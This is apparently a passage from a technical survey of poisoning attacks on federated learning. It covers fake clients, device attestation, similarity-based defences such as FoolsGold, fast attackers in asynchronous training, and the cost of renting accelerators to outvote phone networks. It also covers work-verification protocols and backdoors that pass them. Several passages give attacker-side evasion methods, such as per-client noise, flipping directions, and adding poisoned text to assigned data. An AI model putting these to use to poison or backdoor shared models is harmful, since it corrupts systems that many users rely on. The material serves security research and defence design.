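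A server could ask each client for an account or a phone number, but an attacker may be able to buy these in bulk. Device attestation is a stronger check, in which a secure chip in the phone signs a statement that the phone is genuine and is running approved software, and the server verifies the signature. An emulator has no such chip, so if the check works, an attacker can no longer run hundreds of clients on one fast computer.

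The attacker could still buy real phones. If a used phone costs $50, the 240 clients in the PoisonedFL tests would cost $12,000, and 2,400 would cost $120,000. Attestation therefore doesn't cap the number of clients, but it makes the attacker pay for each one, and a faster processor doesn't lower that cost.

How much a real phone helps the attacker depends on what the attestation covers. If it only confirms that the phone is genuine, the attacker can still send any update from it. If it also confirms that the approved training program produced the update, the attacker can't use MPAF or PoisonedFL and has to poison the training data on the phone instead, which neither kind of check would detect.

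Identity checks are easiest in cross-silo learning, where the clients are institutions. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* acknowledges that banks and hospitals often verify one another before training a model together, which makes fake clients much harder to add. These checks don't protect against an insider at a genuine institution.

John Douceur showed in 2002 that without an authority to vouch for identities, an attacker with enough resources can almost always present more than one identity. The server then has to look for fake clients by their behaviour.

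### Looking for clients that act alike

FoolsGold assumes that fake clients with the same goal send more similar updates than benign clients with different data. The server adds up each client's past updates and compares the directions of the totals. In simplified form, client $i$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i}\, \cos(H_i, H_j),$$

where $H_i$ is the sum of the client's past updates. The cosine is 1 if two totals point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A benign client whose closest match has a cosine of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.7. If 200 fake clients all send the same update, each gets a weight of zero, so adding another 200 gains the attacker nothing.

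FoolsGold can't detect an attacker who controls only one client, because there is no second malicious client to compare it with. This may partly explain why FoolsGold gave so little protection against a fixed trigger in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, where the server selected only about one malicious client per round.

An attacker with many clients can make their updates differ to avoid detection. The eight defences in the PoisonedFL tests don't include FoolsGold, but the paper also tests a similar idea. The server measures how close each client's updates are to their nearest neighbours over 20 rounds, sorts the clients into two groups and removes the group whose updates are closest together. This easily catches the basic attack, in which all the fake clients send identical updates. The attacker then adds different random noise to each fake client's update, which takes very little computation.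 On CIFAR-10, once the noise was about 1.2 times as large as the update, the server no longer detected the fake clients and the model's error rate was around 90%.

The same noise might not work against FoolsGold, because FoolsGold compares the totals of clients' updates across rounds. If two fake clients send the same large update in every round, each adding its own fresh noise 1.2 times as large, the cosine between their updates in a single round is about 0.41. Over 20 rounds, the noise largely cancels out while the shared part adds up, so the cosine between their totals rises to about 0.93. FoolsGold would cut their weights to about 0.07. But the attacker could have each client reuse its own noise in every round, which would keep the cosine at 0.41. This is only a calculation, and FoolsGold's actual performance would also depend on how similar the benign clients are.

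PoisonedFL always pushes each parameter in the same direction, so a server can also look for clients whose updates are too consistent over time. This defense worked until the attacker randomly reversed about 8% of the directions in each round. The server then detected none of the fake clients, and the attack was still effective.

FoolsGold also requires the server to see each client's update and recognise the client when it returns. Some systems protect privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. As Lian and colleagues point out, this makes it impossible to compare updates. If registration is open, an attacker can replace a fake client that has a suspicious history with a new one.

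## How faster hardware gives a client more updates

In synchronous training, a client sends at most one update per round, however fast its hardware is. Asynchronous training has no such limit, because the server uses updates as they arrive. A client that finishes sooner can start again sooner, so an attacker with fast hardware may get more updates into the model without controlling more clients.

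### Training without rounds

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, describe the basic asynchronous procedure. The server sends the model to every client and waits for any one of them to reply. When client *i* returns its update *g*, the server changes the model at once:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta\, g_i^{\,t-\tau_i} .$$

The server then sends the new model to that client, which starts training again. Here $\eta$ sets the size of the change, and $\tau_i$ is the update's staleness, the number of times the server has changed the model since the client received its copy. If a fast client takes 10 seconds and a slow one takes 60, the fast client sends six updates a minute and the slow client sends one. By the time the slow client replies, the server has changed the model at least five times.

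In semi-asynchronous training, the server collects several updates before it changes the model. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, proposed a widely used version called FedBuff:

1. The server keeps a fixed number of clients training at the same time.
2. When a client finishes, the server puts its update in a buffer and gives a new task to an available client.
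3. When the buffer holds *K* updates, the server averages them, changes the model and empties the buffer.

FedBuff's recommended buffer size is *K* = 10. With 1,000 clients training at once, FedBuff changes the model after every 10 updates, while a synchronous server waits for all 1,000. To reach 90% accuracy on a set of face photographs, FedBuff needed about 31,900 client updates, while the best synchronous method needed 104,000. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) points out that with a buffer of one, the method becomes ordinary asynchronous training. Some servers empty the buffer at fixed intervals instead of waiting for it to fill.

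A stale update suits the current model less well, so many servers give it less weight. FedBuff multiplies each update by

$$s(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\tau}} .$$

An update three versions behind counts half as much as a fresh one, and an update eight versions behind counts a third as much.

### The attacker's share of the updates

Suppose each of *n* benign clients sends one update per unit of time, and each of *m* malicious clients sends *r*. The benign clients send *n* updates in total and the malicious ones send *mr*, so the attacker's share is

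$$\frac{mr}{mr+n} .$$

The table shows this share for 5 malicious and 95 benign clients.

| Malicious clients' speed relative to benign ones (*r*) | Attacker's share of updates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 20.8% |
| 10 | 34.5% |
| 19 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 72.5% |

The attacker submits half of the updates when *r* equals *n*/*m*. Extra updates help the attacker even when they come from the same clients. Lian and colleagues found that one attacker submitting four updates did nearly as well as four attackers submitting one each.

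The formula assumes that the server accepts every update, weights all updates equally, sets no limit on how often a client can send, and gives each client a new task as soon as it finishes. It also depends on clients' update rates, which can differ much less than their processor speeds. The phone in the earlier deadline example trains for 60 seconds and spends 40 seconds on communication. A device with a processor ten times as fast and the same connection takes 46 seconds, so *r* is only 2.2 and five such devices send 10.3% of the updates.

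Waiting between tasks reduces the advantage further. FedBuff may give the next task to a different client, and usually would in a federation of millions of phones. If a client waits 30 minutes between tasks, cutting its training time from 60 seconds to 6 raises the number of updates it sends by only 3%. The formula therefore fits a small group of hospitals that train continuously much better than it fits a large network of phones.

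An attacker also has to choose between sending better updates and sending more of them. In the earlier example, A3FL took 19.75 times as much computation as benign training. Ignoring communication, a device ten times as fast as a benign client would run A3FL about half as often as the benign client trains, and five such devices would send 2.6% of the updates. But if the phone in the example skips its 60 seconds of training and sends random numbers, it can send updates 2.5 times as often.

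The discount for stale updates can increase a fast attacker's influence further. In the case with *r* = 10 and a FedBuff server with *K* = 10, the clients send 145 updates per unit of time, so the server changes the model 14.5 times while a benign client trains, but only about 1.5 times while a malicious client does. The discount multiplies the benign updates by about 0.25 and the malicious ones by about 0.64. This raises the attacker's share of the weight from 34.5% to about 57%, although the attacker controls only 5% of the clients.

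### Limiting how often each client can send

A server can cap the number of updates that it accepts from each client. If the cap is *c* updates per unit of time, the attacker's share becomes

$$\frac{m\,\min(r,c)}{m\,\min(r,c)+n} ,$$

provided that benign clients stay below the cap. With a cap of one, the five malicious clients are back to 5%, whatever their hardware. With a cap of two, they have 9.5%.

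The cap also affects fast benign clients. Suppose that 20 of the 95 benign clients send five updates per unit of time and the other 75 send one. Without a cap, the five malicious clients send 50 of the 225 updates, or 22.2%. A cap of one update per unit of time cuts their share to 5%, but the server also loses 80 of the 175 benign updates and much of the speed that asynchronous training was meant to provide.

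Kardam, an early defence for asynchronous training, limits how many updates in a row the server may receive from one client, according to *Zeno++* (2019), which proposes a different defence. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) explains that this "frequency filter" stops malicious clients from crowding out honest ones, but criticises it as too harsh for asynchronous systems. Kardam also removes updates that change too abruptly. In tests with three malicious clients, *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) found that Kardam's filters removed similar proportions of benign and malicious updates, and training failed.

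A per-client limit also does not stop an attacker from getting more updates by registering more clients. If the attacker registers 50 clients instead of five, a cap of one update per client still leaves it with 50 of 145 updates, the same share it had with five clients that were ten times as fast.

### When a synchronous server leaves out slow clients

Fast hardware can also raise the attacker's share in synchronous training, because a round deadline removes slow benign clients. Suppose a round has 10 malicious clients and 90 benign ones. If the deadline excludes 40 of the benign clients and none of the malicious ones, the attacker's share rises from 10% to 10/60, or 16.7%. With *d* benign clients excluded, it is

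$$\frac{m}{m+n-d} .$$

Here the attacker only has to be fast enough to meet the deadline.

Over-selection has a similar effect. The FedBuff paper discusses a system that over-selects by 30% and notes that this biases which clients the model learns from. If such a server selects 130 clients, 13 of them malicious, and keeps the fastest 100, the attacker can raise its share from 10% to at most 13%.

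Some servers favour fast clients before training starts. In FedCS, which Nishio and Yonetani proposed in 2018, candidate clients report their computing power, connection and data to the server. The server estimates how long each would take and tries to fit as many as possible into the deadline. If an attacker controls the 10 fastest of 100 candidates and the server has room for 40, the attacker gets 25% of the places.

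An attacker could falsely claim to have fast hardware. If it then trained normally on a slow phone, it would miss the deadline and gain nothing, but it could reply on time by skipping training.

Oort, a selection system that Lai, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives more weight to how useful a client's data is. It estimates this partly from the client's training loss, since a large loss suggests that the model can still learn from that data. If a client takes *t* seconds and this exceeds the preferred time *T*, Oort multiplies the client's score by $(T/t)^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, a client that takes twice the preferred time keeps a quarter of its score.

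Clients that finish in less than *T* get no bonus, so very fast hardware helps an attacker less under Oort than in asynchronous training. A malicious client could instead report a false loss, which takes no computation, just like reporting a false number of training examples.

### An attack that assumes fast malicious clients

*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an untargeted attack on semi-asynchronous training that relies on both better-crafted and more frequent updates. The paper assumes the attacker has "very strong processing power" and can prepare malicious updates in less time than the fastest benign client needs for ordinary training.

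The attacker takes advantage of the fact that the server has to tolerate stale benign updates, which can look unusual. It prepares its own updates in three steps:

1. It trains a "seed" model to give wrong answers.
2. For each malicious client, it trains a model that partly imitates the seed and partly learns the correct labels. It continues until the model's error is low enough to pass for that of a stale benign model, or until it reaches a limit of 15 rounds.
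3. It scales the model's parameters so that the result is no further from the current shared model than a stale benign update might be.

To estimate what a stale benign update looks like, the attacker uses an old model from one of its own clients.

The main tests have 60 clients, 12 of them malicious. Benign clients take between one and six units of time to train, spread evenly, and the server empties its buffer after every unit. The malicious clients send an update every time. With eight benign clients at each speed, the benign clients send on average

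$$8\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15+\tfrac16\right)=19.6$$

updates per round, and the malicious clients send 12. The attacker therefore has 20% of the clients but about 38% of the updates. If the server also weights each update by one over its staleness, as the standard undefended version does, the attacker's share of the weight is about 50%.

On Fashion-MNIST, with the data spread evenly across clients, the attack reduced accuracy by 58.8 percentage points when the server used the median, compared with 7.1 points for the best of six other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 56.7 and 14.8 points. But against FLARE, a defence that compares how clients' models represent data internally, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.6 points, less than the 44.6 points from simply changing the labels of training examples.

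These results don't show how much the extra speed contributed, because the clients in the other attacks kept their ordinary speeds. Pang and colleagues say this partly explains why those attacks did so little damage. A fair comparison would run the other attacks at full speed, or the new one at ordinary speed. Other tests removed each of the three steps in turn, but none changed the malicious clients' speed.

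The closest thing to a test of relative speed is an experiment in which the longest benign training time was set to three, six or nine units. The attack did more damage when benign clients were slower. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of stale updates, which makes malicious ones easier to hide. But if the training times were again spread evenly, the attacker's share of updates also rose, from about 29% to 38% and then 44%. That could also explain the extra damage, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

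The attack also requires a great deal of computation. A benign client makes one pass over its data. If each round of optimisation is also one pass, the attacker may have to make 180 passes for its 12 clients, plus the work on the seed model, in less time than the fastest benign client takes to make one. This speed can be assumed in a simulation, but a real attacker would have to pay for the hardware to achieve it.

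Pang and colleagues also tested attackers with weak hardware by making the slowest 20% of clients malicious. Two simple attacks did more damage in semi-asynchronous training than in fully asynchronous training, where slow clients rarely get to change the model. However, the comparison used the same number of rounds, and a fully asynchronous round contains only one update, so the difference may partly come from the number of malicious updates. The share formula also implies that slow attackers send few updates. With *r* = 0.2, five malicious clients out of 100 send only about 1%.

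Pang and colleagues suggest a possible defence in which the server randomly chooses a limited number of updates from each level of staleness. In their main setting, the freshest level contains 12 malicious and eight benign updates. If the server kept at most four updates per level, on average 2.4 of the four chosen from that level would be malicious, and the attacker's share of all the updates used would fall from 38% to about 15%. The server would also discard about a third of the benign updates, which fits their warning that the defence could make the model worse when nobody is attacking.

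### One vote per update or one vote per client

Robust rules such as the median need a benign majority, but in asynchronous training it matters whether that majority is of clients or of updates. Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, argue for counting updates, because fast clients contribute more of them. Their server keeps each client's latest update and weights it by the number of updates the client has sent so far. The weighted median is then the value with half the total weight, rather than half the clients, on either side.

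Their guarantee requires malicious clients to send less than half of all updates at every point in training. With 5 malicious clients out of 100, it therefore no longer applies when those clients are 19 times as fast as the others. It also weakens before that. The error bound for the weighted median contains the factor

$$\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the malicious share of updates. At equal speeds $\lambda$ is 5% and the factor is 1.1. With malicious clients ten times as fast, it is 4.5.

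In tests on CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, eight of them malicious, Dahan and Levy found that weighted rules gave more accurate models than unweighted ones. The malicious clients were 47% of the total but sent only 30% or 40% of the updates, so weighting reduced their influence. If five of 100 clients were malicious and very fast, weighting would instead raise their influence from 5% to 34.5%. Weighting by update count is therefore a good choice when the fast clients are mostly benign, but the server can't easily tell whether they are.

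The defence proposed in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* divides updates among several buffers, averages each buffer and takes the median of the averages. If the server always puts a client's updates in the same buffer, a fast client can spoil only that buffer. With ten buffers, three malicious clients could then affect at most three, whatever their speed.

SecureAFL, the defence that Gao and colleagues introduce, gives each client one vote. When an update arrives, the server first checks whether it has changed too abruptly since the client's previous one:

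$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}} \rVert} .$$

The numerator measures how much the client's update has changed, and the denominator how much the shared model it trained on has changed. The server accepts the update if this ratio is no higher than 80% of the ratios recorded so far. It then estimates what every other client would have sent, based on their past updates, and takes the median of the real update and the estimates. If it rejects the real update, it uses only the estimates.

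A client that sends ten times as many updates still counts only once in each median. But speed could affect the filter, because the server also records the ratios of rejected updates. An attacker who sends 34.5% of the updates could fill the record with high values and raise the threshold. If all the attacker's ratios were higher than the benign ones, the filter would reject the highest 20% of all values and let through about 42% of the malicious updates. The median would still limit their effect as long as most clients were benign.

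Gao and colleagues tested the defence against ten attacks. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. The error rates are for ordinary images, and the last column gives the success rate of a backdoor attack that scales up its updates. The adaptive attack is untargeted and tailored to the server's defence.

| Server rule | Error, no attack | Error, random noise | Error, adaptive attack | Backdoor success |
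|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Kardam | 25% | 45% | 87% | 42% |
| Separate buffers | 29% | 81% | 89% | 97% |
| Zeno++ | 23% | 33% | 32% | 54% |
| SecureAFL | 23% | 30% | 35% | 3% |

Zeno++ did slightly better than SecureAFL against the adaptive attack, but Zeno++ needs a trusted dataset on the server. On Fashion-MNIST, SecureAFL had the lowest error among the defences compared when 40% of the clients were malicious.

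None of these tests gives the attacker faster hardware. In each round, the server picks a client at random and gives it a randomly chosen model between zero and ten versions old. On average, malicious clients therefore send updates as often as benign ones, and their updates are just as stale. Gao and colleagues also raised the maximum delay to 50 versions, but they did so for all clients.

*PoiSAFL* assumes fast attackers but does not measure how much their speed adds to the attack, and *SecureAFL* assumes equal speeds. The 34.5% and 50% figures for five malicious clients are therefore the attacker's calculated, not measured, share of updates. The damage from that share would depend on what the updates contain and on whether the server counts clients or updates.

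## Whether an attacker can outspend benign clients where computation earns influence

In most federated learning, fast hardware increases an attacker's influence only indirectly, by letting the attacker send updates sooner or, where anyone can join, run fake clients. Some systems instead admit participants, or give them more influence, based on the computation they do. In these systems, an attacker can gain influence directly by doing more computation, and how much it needs depends on the hardware the benign participants own.

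In volunteer training, people lend their computers to train a model on public data. Open training networks pay anyone who joins. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, a 2025 technical primer, describes a network that pays each participant in proportion to its work. Some federated learning designs use a proof-of-work ledger, a shared record without a central operator. A computer can add entries to it only after solving a puzzle by trial and error.

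### Douceur's limit on resource tests

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), considers a system that has no authority to confirm identities. Two identities can then prove directly that they belong to different machines only by doing something together that one machine couldn't do alone. The test can use communication, storage or computation. For computation, the examiner sends each identity a random number *y*, and the identity has to find *x* and *z* within a time limit such that

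$$\mathrm{LSB}_n\big(\mathrm{hash}(x\,|\,y\,|\,z)\big) = 0 .$$

The equation requires the last *n* bits of the hash to be zero. Because the hash function's output is unpredictable, an identity can only try one combination after another. Each extra bit doubles the expected work, but the examiner can check an answer with a single hash.

Let $r_M$ be the resources of the weakest participant that the system must admit, $r_f$ the attacker's resources and $\rho = r_f / r_M$ their ratio. Douceur's first lemma is that the attacker can present

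$$g = \lfloor \rho \rfloor$$

identities, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The proof is short. The weakest participant must be able to pass the test, so $g\,r_M$ is enough to pass it *g* times, and the attacker has at least that much. An attacker with 7.8 times the minimum can pass as seven participants.

A test can limit the attacker to this number of identities only if all identities take it at the same time. Otherwise, as Douceur's second lemma states, the attacker can reuse one machine to pass the test for any number of identities, one after another.

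The lemma explains why a test calibrated to weak phones favours an attacker with a data centre. Top-tier phones score about four times as high as bottom-tier ones, so one top-tier phone could pass as four bottom-tier phones. A processor 1,000 times as fast as a weak phone could pass as 1,000 of them. If the puzzle were four times harder, the processor would still get 250 identities, but the bottom-tier phones would fail, and they make up 40.6% of the total in Zanella and colleagues' countrywide catalogue.

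Benign users also leave most of their computing capacity unused in such a test, because each presents only one identity however fast the phone is. The attacker turns all its computation into identities, so it has to match only the minimum computation the test requires of each phone, not the total the phones could do.

Douceur concludes that resource tests work only if participants have nearly identical resources and the tests are coordinated across the whole system, and that neither condition is realistic at large scale. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* nevertheless found that resource testing was the most commonly proposed remedy.

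### The price of matching a million phones

Suppose influence is proportional to computation, and a million phones each supply $10^{12}$ operations a second. An attacker can match them with 1,000 accelerators, the processors that data centres use for machine learning, if each supplies $10^{15}$:

$$10^6 \times 10^{12} = 10^3 \times 10^{15} = 10^{18} .$$

The attacker would then have half of the total. An H100, a widely used accelerator, has an advertised peak of roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives the H100's median on-demand price in November 2026 as $3.92 an hour, so 1,000 H100s would cost $3,920 an hour.

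Hardware rarely reaches its peak speed in training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that gives a more realistic figure. Participants across the internet trained a language model with 72 billion parameters, and each needed at least eight B200 accelerators, a newer type than the H100. In every 20-minute window, a participant took 30 training steps on batches of 192 texts, each 2,048 tokens (word fragments) long. At about six operations per parameter for each token, one B200 sustained

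$$\frac{6 \times 72 \times 10^9 \times 30 \times 192 \times 2048}{1200 \times 8} \approx 5.3 \times 10^{14}$$

operations a second. This assumes that the participant had exactly eight accelerators and that the steps filled the window.

Phones also slow down because they heat up and have limited memory. The table includes a case where each phone sustains a tenth of its nominal speed, which is an assumption, not a measurement. It also uses Abad and colleagues' figure that only around 5% of devices in a cross-device network are available at a time. The prices use Sarı's median of $7.99 an hour for a B200.

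| Phones active at once | Sustained speed per phone | B200s needed to match them | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $10^{12}$ | about 1,880 | about $15,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{11}$ | 189 | $1,510 |
| 50,000 | $10^{12}$ | 95 | $759 |
| 50,000 | $10^{11}$ | 10 | $80 |

In the last case, an attacker could match a network of a million registered phones for $80 an hour, or about $13,400 a week. The true cost may be several times higher, because a model small enough for phones would probably use a B200 less efficiently than a 72-billion-parameter model does. Even at a tenth of the efficiency, the attacker would pay only about $800 an hour.

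Rental prices vary much less than these assumptions do. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its B200 price to $8.50 an hour in October 2026. Customers may pay less than the advertised rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the transaction price at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53 in mid-October. Sarı finds that customers who accept interruptions get discounts of about 46% on the newest accelerators, which would cut the $80 to about $43.

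Supply could be a bigger obstacle for large attacks. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush to rent accelerators and a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. Only 15% of the B200 listings in Sarı's index were confirmed as available, although the index counts catalogue entries, not machines. An attacker could probably find ten B200s much more easily than 1,880.

None of these purchases would gain weight in a federation that gives each verified phone one equal vote.

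### When the benign members own data centres

Matching the participants in the Covenant-72B run would have cost far more than matching the phones in the last row. On average, 16.9 participants contributed to each update, using at least 135 B200 GPUs in total. Renting that many would cost about $1,080 an hour. At 11.8 million tokens per participant per round, with 70 seconds of communication after each 20-minute window, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 81 days. Renting the GPUs for that long would cost about $2.1 million.

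The price of a single identity differs even more. A participant in Covenant-72B needs eight B200s, which cost $64 an hour. If each phone sustains $10^{11}$ operations a second, one B200 can do the work of about 5,300 phones, so each phone identity costs an attacker 0.15 cents an hour. By Douceur's lemma, an attacker with eight B200s could pass as about 42,000 phones but only one Covenant-72B participant.

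However, an attacker may not have to match the whole network if the network accepts only a limited number of updates. Covenant-72B accepted at most 20 per round. An attacker could fill ten of those places with 80 B200s, for about $640 an hour, if its updates scored well enough to displace benign ones.

The scores come from Gauntlet, a system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A validator, a computer that assesses other participants' work, applies an update $\Delta$ to the model $\theta$ and measures how far the error $L$ falls on a sample of the training data:

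$$\text{score} = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta) .$$

The factor $\beta$ sets the size of the trial step. Participants that processed more data tended to score higher. In the first run, the 15 highest-ranked participants shared the weight equally and the rest received none. More computation could therefore help an attacker reach the top 15, but could not give it more weight than the others in that group.

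Gauntlet's payments discourage participants from splitting their hardware among several identities, because payments rise with the square of a participant's score above the lowest in the network. If that margin grew in proportion to the number of processors, ten processors would earn 100 units as one participant but only ten units in total as ten separate participants. This deters people who want money, but an attacker who wants several places may accept the lower payment, and anything it earns helps cover the cost of renting hardware.

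A simple pass mark creates the opposite incentive. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) analyses a private payment scheme in which *K* fake participants that just pass the quality threshold collect $K/(n+K)$ of the rewards, where *n* is the number of honest participants. With 100 honest participants and 25 fake ones, the attacker collects 20% of the rewards. It could spend them on more hardware, but the rewards do not directly give it weight in the model's average.

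An attacker could also try to influence the validators. In the first Gauntlet run, the validator with the largest token deposit chose the list of top participants. Buying tokens might therefore give an attacker more control than renting accelerators. *PoCQ* (2026) warns that where participants vote on one another's work, malicious validators can collude to reject valid updates.

### How volunteers can check one another's gradients

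A low error score doesn't prove how a participant produced its update. In volunteer training on public data, the other participants can repeat the calculation. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, propose a protocol that does this without a trusted server:

1. Each participant computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed determines. It publishes a hash of the result, so it can't change the gradient later without detection.
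2. The participants combine their gradients by robust aggregation.
3. A joint random draw then selects *m* validators and a participant for each to check. The validators recompute those gradients instead of computing their own for the next step.
4. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone else repeats the calculation. The participants ban the accused if the report is correct and the accuser if it is false.

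With *n* participants and a malicious share $\delta$, a participant that submits a false gradient has a chance of at least

$$p = \frac{m(1-\delta)}{n}$$

of facing a benign validator. In the main tests, seven of 16 participants were malicious. One validator per step gives a 3.5% chance, so an attacker could cheat about 28 times on average before a benign validator caught it. The attackers can't tell in advance which steps are safe.

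Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10 under several untargeted attacks, with seven malicious machines out of 16. All the attackers were usually banned within 150 steps of starting their attack. With strong limits on outliers, the model recovered from every attack but one with a single validator. The exception, an attack designed to stay within the normal variation of benign gradients, required two validators, which used an eighth of the group's computation. Without attackers, the final accuracy was at most 0.6% lower than in ordinary training. A language model also recovered from the attacks tested on it, with the same proportion of malicious machines.

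These results are encouraging, but they measure only recovery in ordinary accuracy or error. A backdoor can survive while both look normal, and an attacker that needs only a few poisoned steps might finish before a validator checks it.

#### What newcomers have to do

A banned attacker could return under a new name, so Gorbunov and colleagues add a probation period. A newcomer computes gradients at every step and publishes their hashes, but the other participants leave its gradients out of the average. It gains influence only after randomly chosen validators have approved *T* of them. A missing or false hash leads to a ban, even after the newcomer has become trusted.

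This requirement addresses Douceur's second lemma, because every identity has to keep working at the same time as the others. Suppose an attacker has enough hardware for one participant and divides it between two identities, computing honestly for the first with probability *q* and for the second otherwise. The expected number that survive *T* checks is

$$q^T + (1-q)^T .$$

For *T* = 10 and an even split, this is about 0.002, compared with 1 if the attacker supports a single identity, so splitting the hardware gains almost nothing.

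Probation also makes repeated attacks expensive. An attacker must first complete a probation of about $T/p$ steps. If it cheats at every step once it is trusted, a benign validator catches it after $1/p$ steps on average. It can therefore attack in only one step in $T+1$, or about 9% of steps when $T = 10$. Interruptible rentals would be a poor choice for the attacker, since a single interruption could break its record and make it lose its identity.

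Douceur's first lemma still applies to the protocol. An attacker with enough hardware for 20 participants can support 20 identities, so its influence is proportional to its computation. Gorbunov and colleagues require the attackers' share of all computing power to be below half by at least a small margin. The margin is necessary because malicious validators can approve one another without doing the work and use the time they save to support more identities. In the cheapest phone example, ten rented B200s would be enough to exceed that limit. The convergence proofs cover only a fixed list of participants, and the rule for newcomers is a heuristic.

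### Cheaper checks in open networks

Checking every calculation by repeating it would at least double the total work. *SENTINEL* (2026) gives an example in which 160 of 320 machines would train and the other 160 would only repeat their work. *SENTINEL* instead checks the signals that machines send to one another when each holds different layers of a model.

*Verde* (2025) has several servers run the same training program and compares their results. If the results differ, the protocol finds the training step where they diverged, then the single operation within it, so a referee doesn't have to repeat the whole run. Honest servers can also get different results because different processors round numbers differently, so Verde supplies versions of common operations that give identical results down to the last bit. The total work is at least two but less than ten times that of the original program.

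Random checks take less computation. In *SEDULity* (2025), a design for a ledger that rewards training, each verifier in a group recomputes a few randomly chosen stages of the training. Suppose training has 100 stages and ten honest verifiers each check five. If the trainer cheated in ten stages, the group would miss all of them 0.5% of the time. If it cheated in one, the group would miss it 60% of the time. Sparse checks therefore work better against a trainer who skips a lot of work than against an attacker who needs only one false stage.

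In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick records of a model's behaviour during training with occasional demands to repeat part of the run. They tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and report that it adds little work for the trainer. The method also lets a verifier ask whether the training included or excluded particular data, which a simple count of operations can't show.

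### Correct training on poisoned data

Proof that a participant used computation does not show that it meant well. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) distinguishes attackers with many identities from free riders, who submit low-effort updates to collect rewards. Work checks are well suited to catching free riders, but an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to do all the work.

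Suppose a hospital has to prove that it trained for two epochs on 500 examples. If it puts a trigger on 20 of them, changes their labels and runs the approved program, every gradient is correct for the data it used, so a verifier who repeats the calculation on the same examples gets the same update. The proof would detect random numbers or a scaled update, but not the poisoned labels.

How much a check reveals depends on whether the verifier knows which data the participant should have used:

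| Check | What it confirms | Can an update trained on poisoned data pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | The participant spent computation on a puzzle | Yes |
| Error on clean data | The update improves the model on the test sample | Yes, if it still improves ordinary performance |
| Repeating the training on data the participant supplies | The participant ran the program correctly on those data | Yes |
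| Repeating the training on assigned public data | The participant used the assigned examples and ran the program correctly | No, unless the public data already contain the poison |

Gorbunov and colleagues use the last kind of check. One of their test attacks computes gradients from false labels, and validators can catch it because they have the correct labels. *PoTS* (2025) also relies on known data. Its auditor checks individual training steps of a language model for signs of a backdoor, using the finding that the model's last layers are especially sensitive to backdoors.

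Gauntlet gives participants more freedom. It assigns each participant a share of the data and checks whether their update reduces the error more on that share than on a random sample. This makes copying another participant's update unprofitable, but it doesn't prevent anyone from training on additional data. In the first run, the standard program processed about 400,000 tokens per round, and one H100 had time to process more. An attacker could therefore train on all the assigned text and add some poisoned text. If the update still reduced the error on ordinary text, it could score well. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious participants may escape detection.

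Ledger-based designs can have the same weakness. In *DeRelayL* (2026), trainers publish hashes of their models, and other participants measure the models' performance on public test data. A backdoored model can do well on such a test because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. Solving hash puzzles gives a miner influence over what enters the ledger but provides no information about the training data.

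Federated learning is the hardest case because the data never leave the device. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) points out that the system therefore can't audit how an update was produced, and that exhaustive verification would require too many resources. Even a cryptographic proof that a client ran the approved program would not show that its training examples were genuine.

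Checking the work is still useful because it rules out attacks that need almost no computation, such as MPAF, and forces the attacker to do the full training for every identity. But an attacker with enough money can buy that computation, which costs about $80 an hour in the cheapest phone example.

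## How defences burden benign clients with weak hardware

Requiring clients to prove that they did their training forces an attacker to do computation, but benign clients have to do the same work. Many other defences against poisoning also take computation. A defence that runs on the server adds no work for a weak phone, but one that runs on the clients adds work for every benign client, while a malicious client can skip it.

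### Defences that run on the server

Most robust aggregation rules, including the median and Krum, run entirely on the server and take little time. The eight rules that Dao and colleagues timed each took less than 0.6 seconds per round.

In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) propose FeRA, a server-side defence that requires more computation. The server runs 64 images of its own through each client's model and measures how much the model's internal representations vary. Obioma and colleagues argue that malicious updates are unusually uniform because a backdoor has to work reliably round after round. The server also looks for updates that resemble one another or are unusually large, and cuts the weight of suspicious clients to a tenth.

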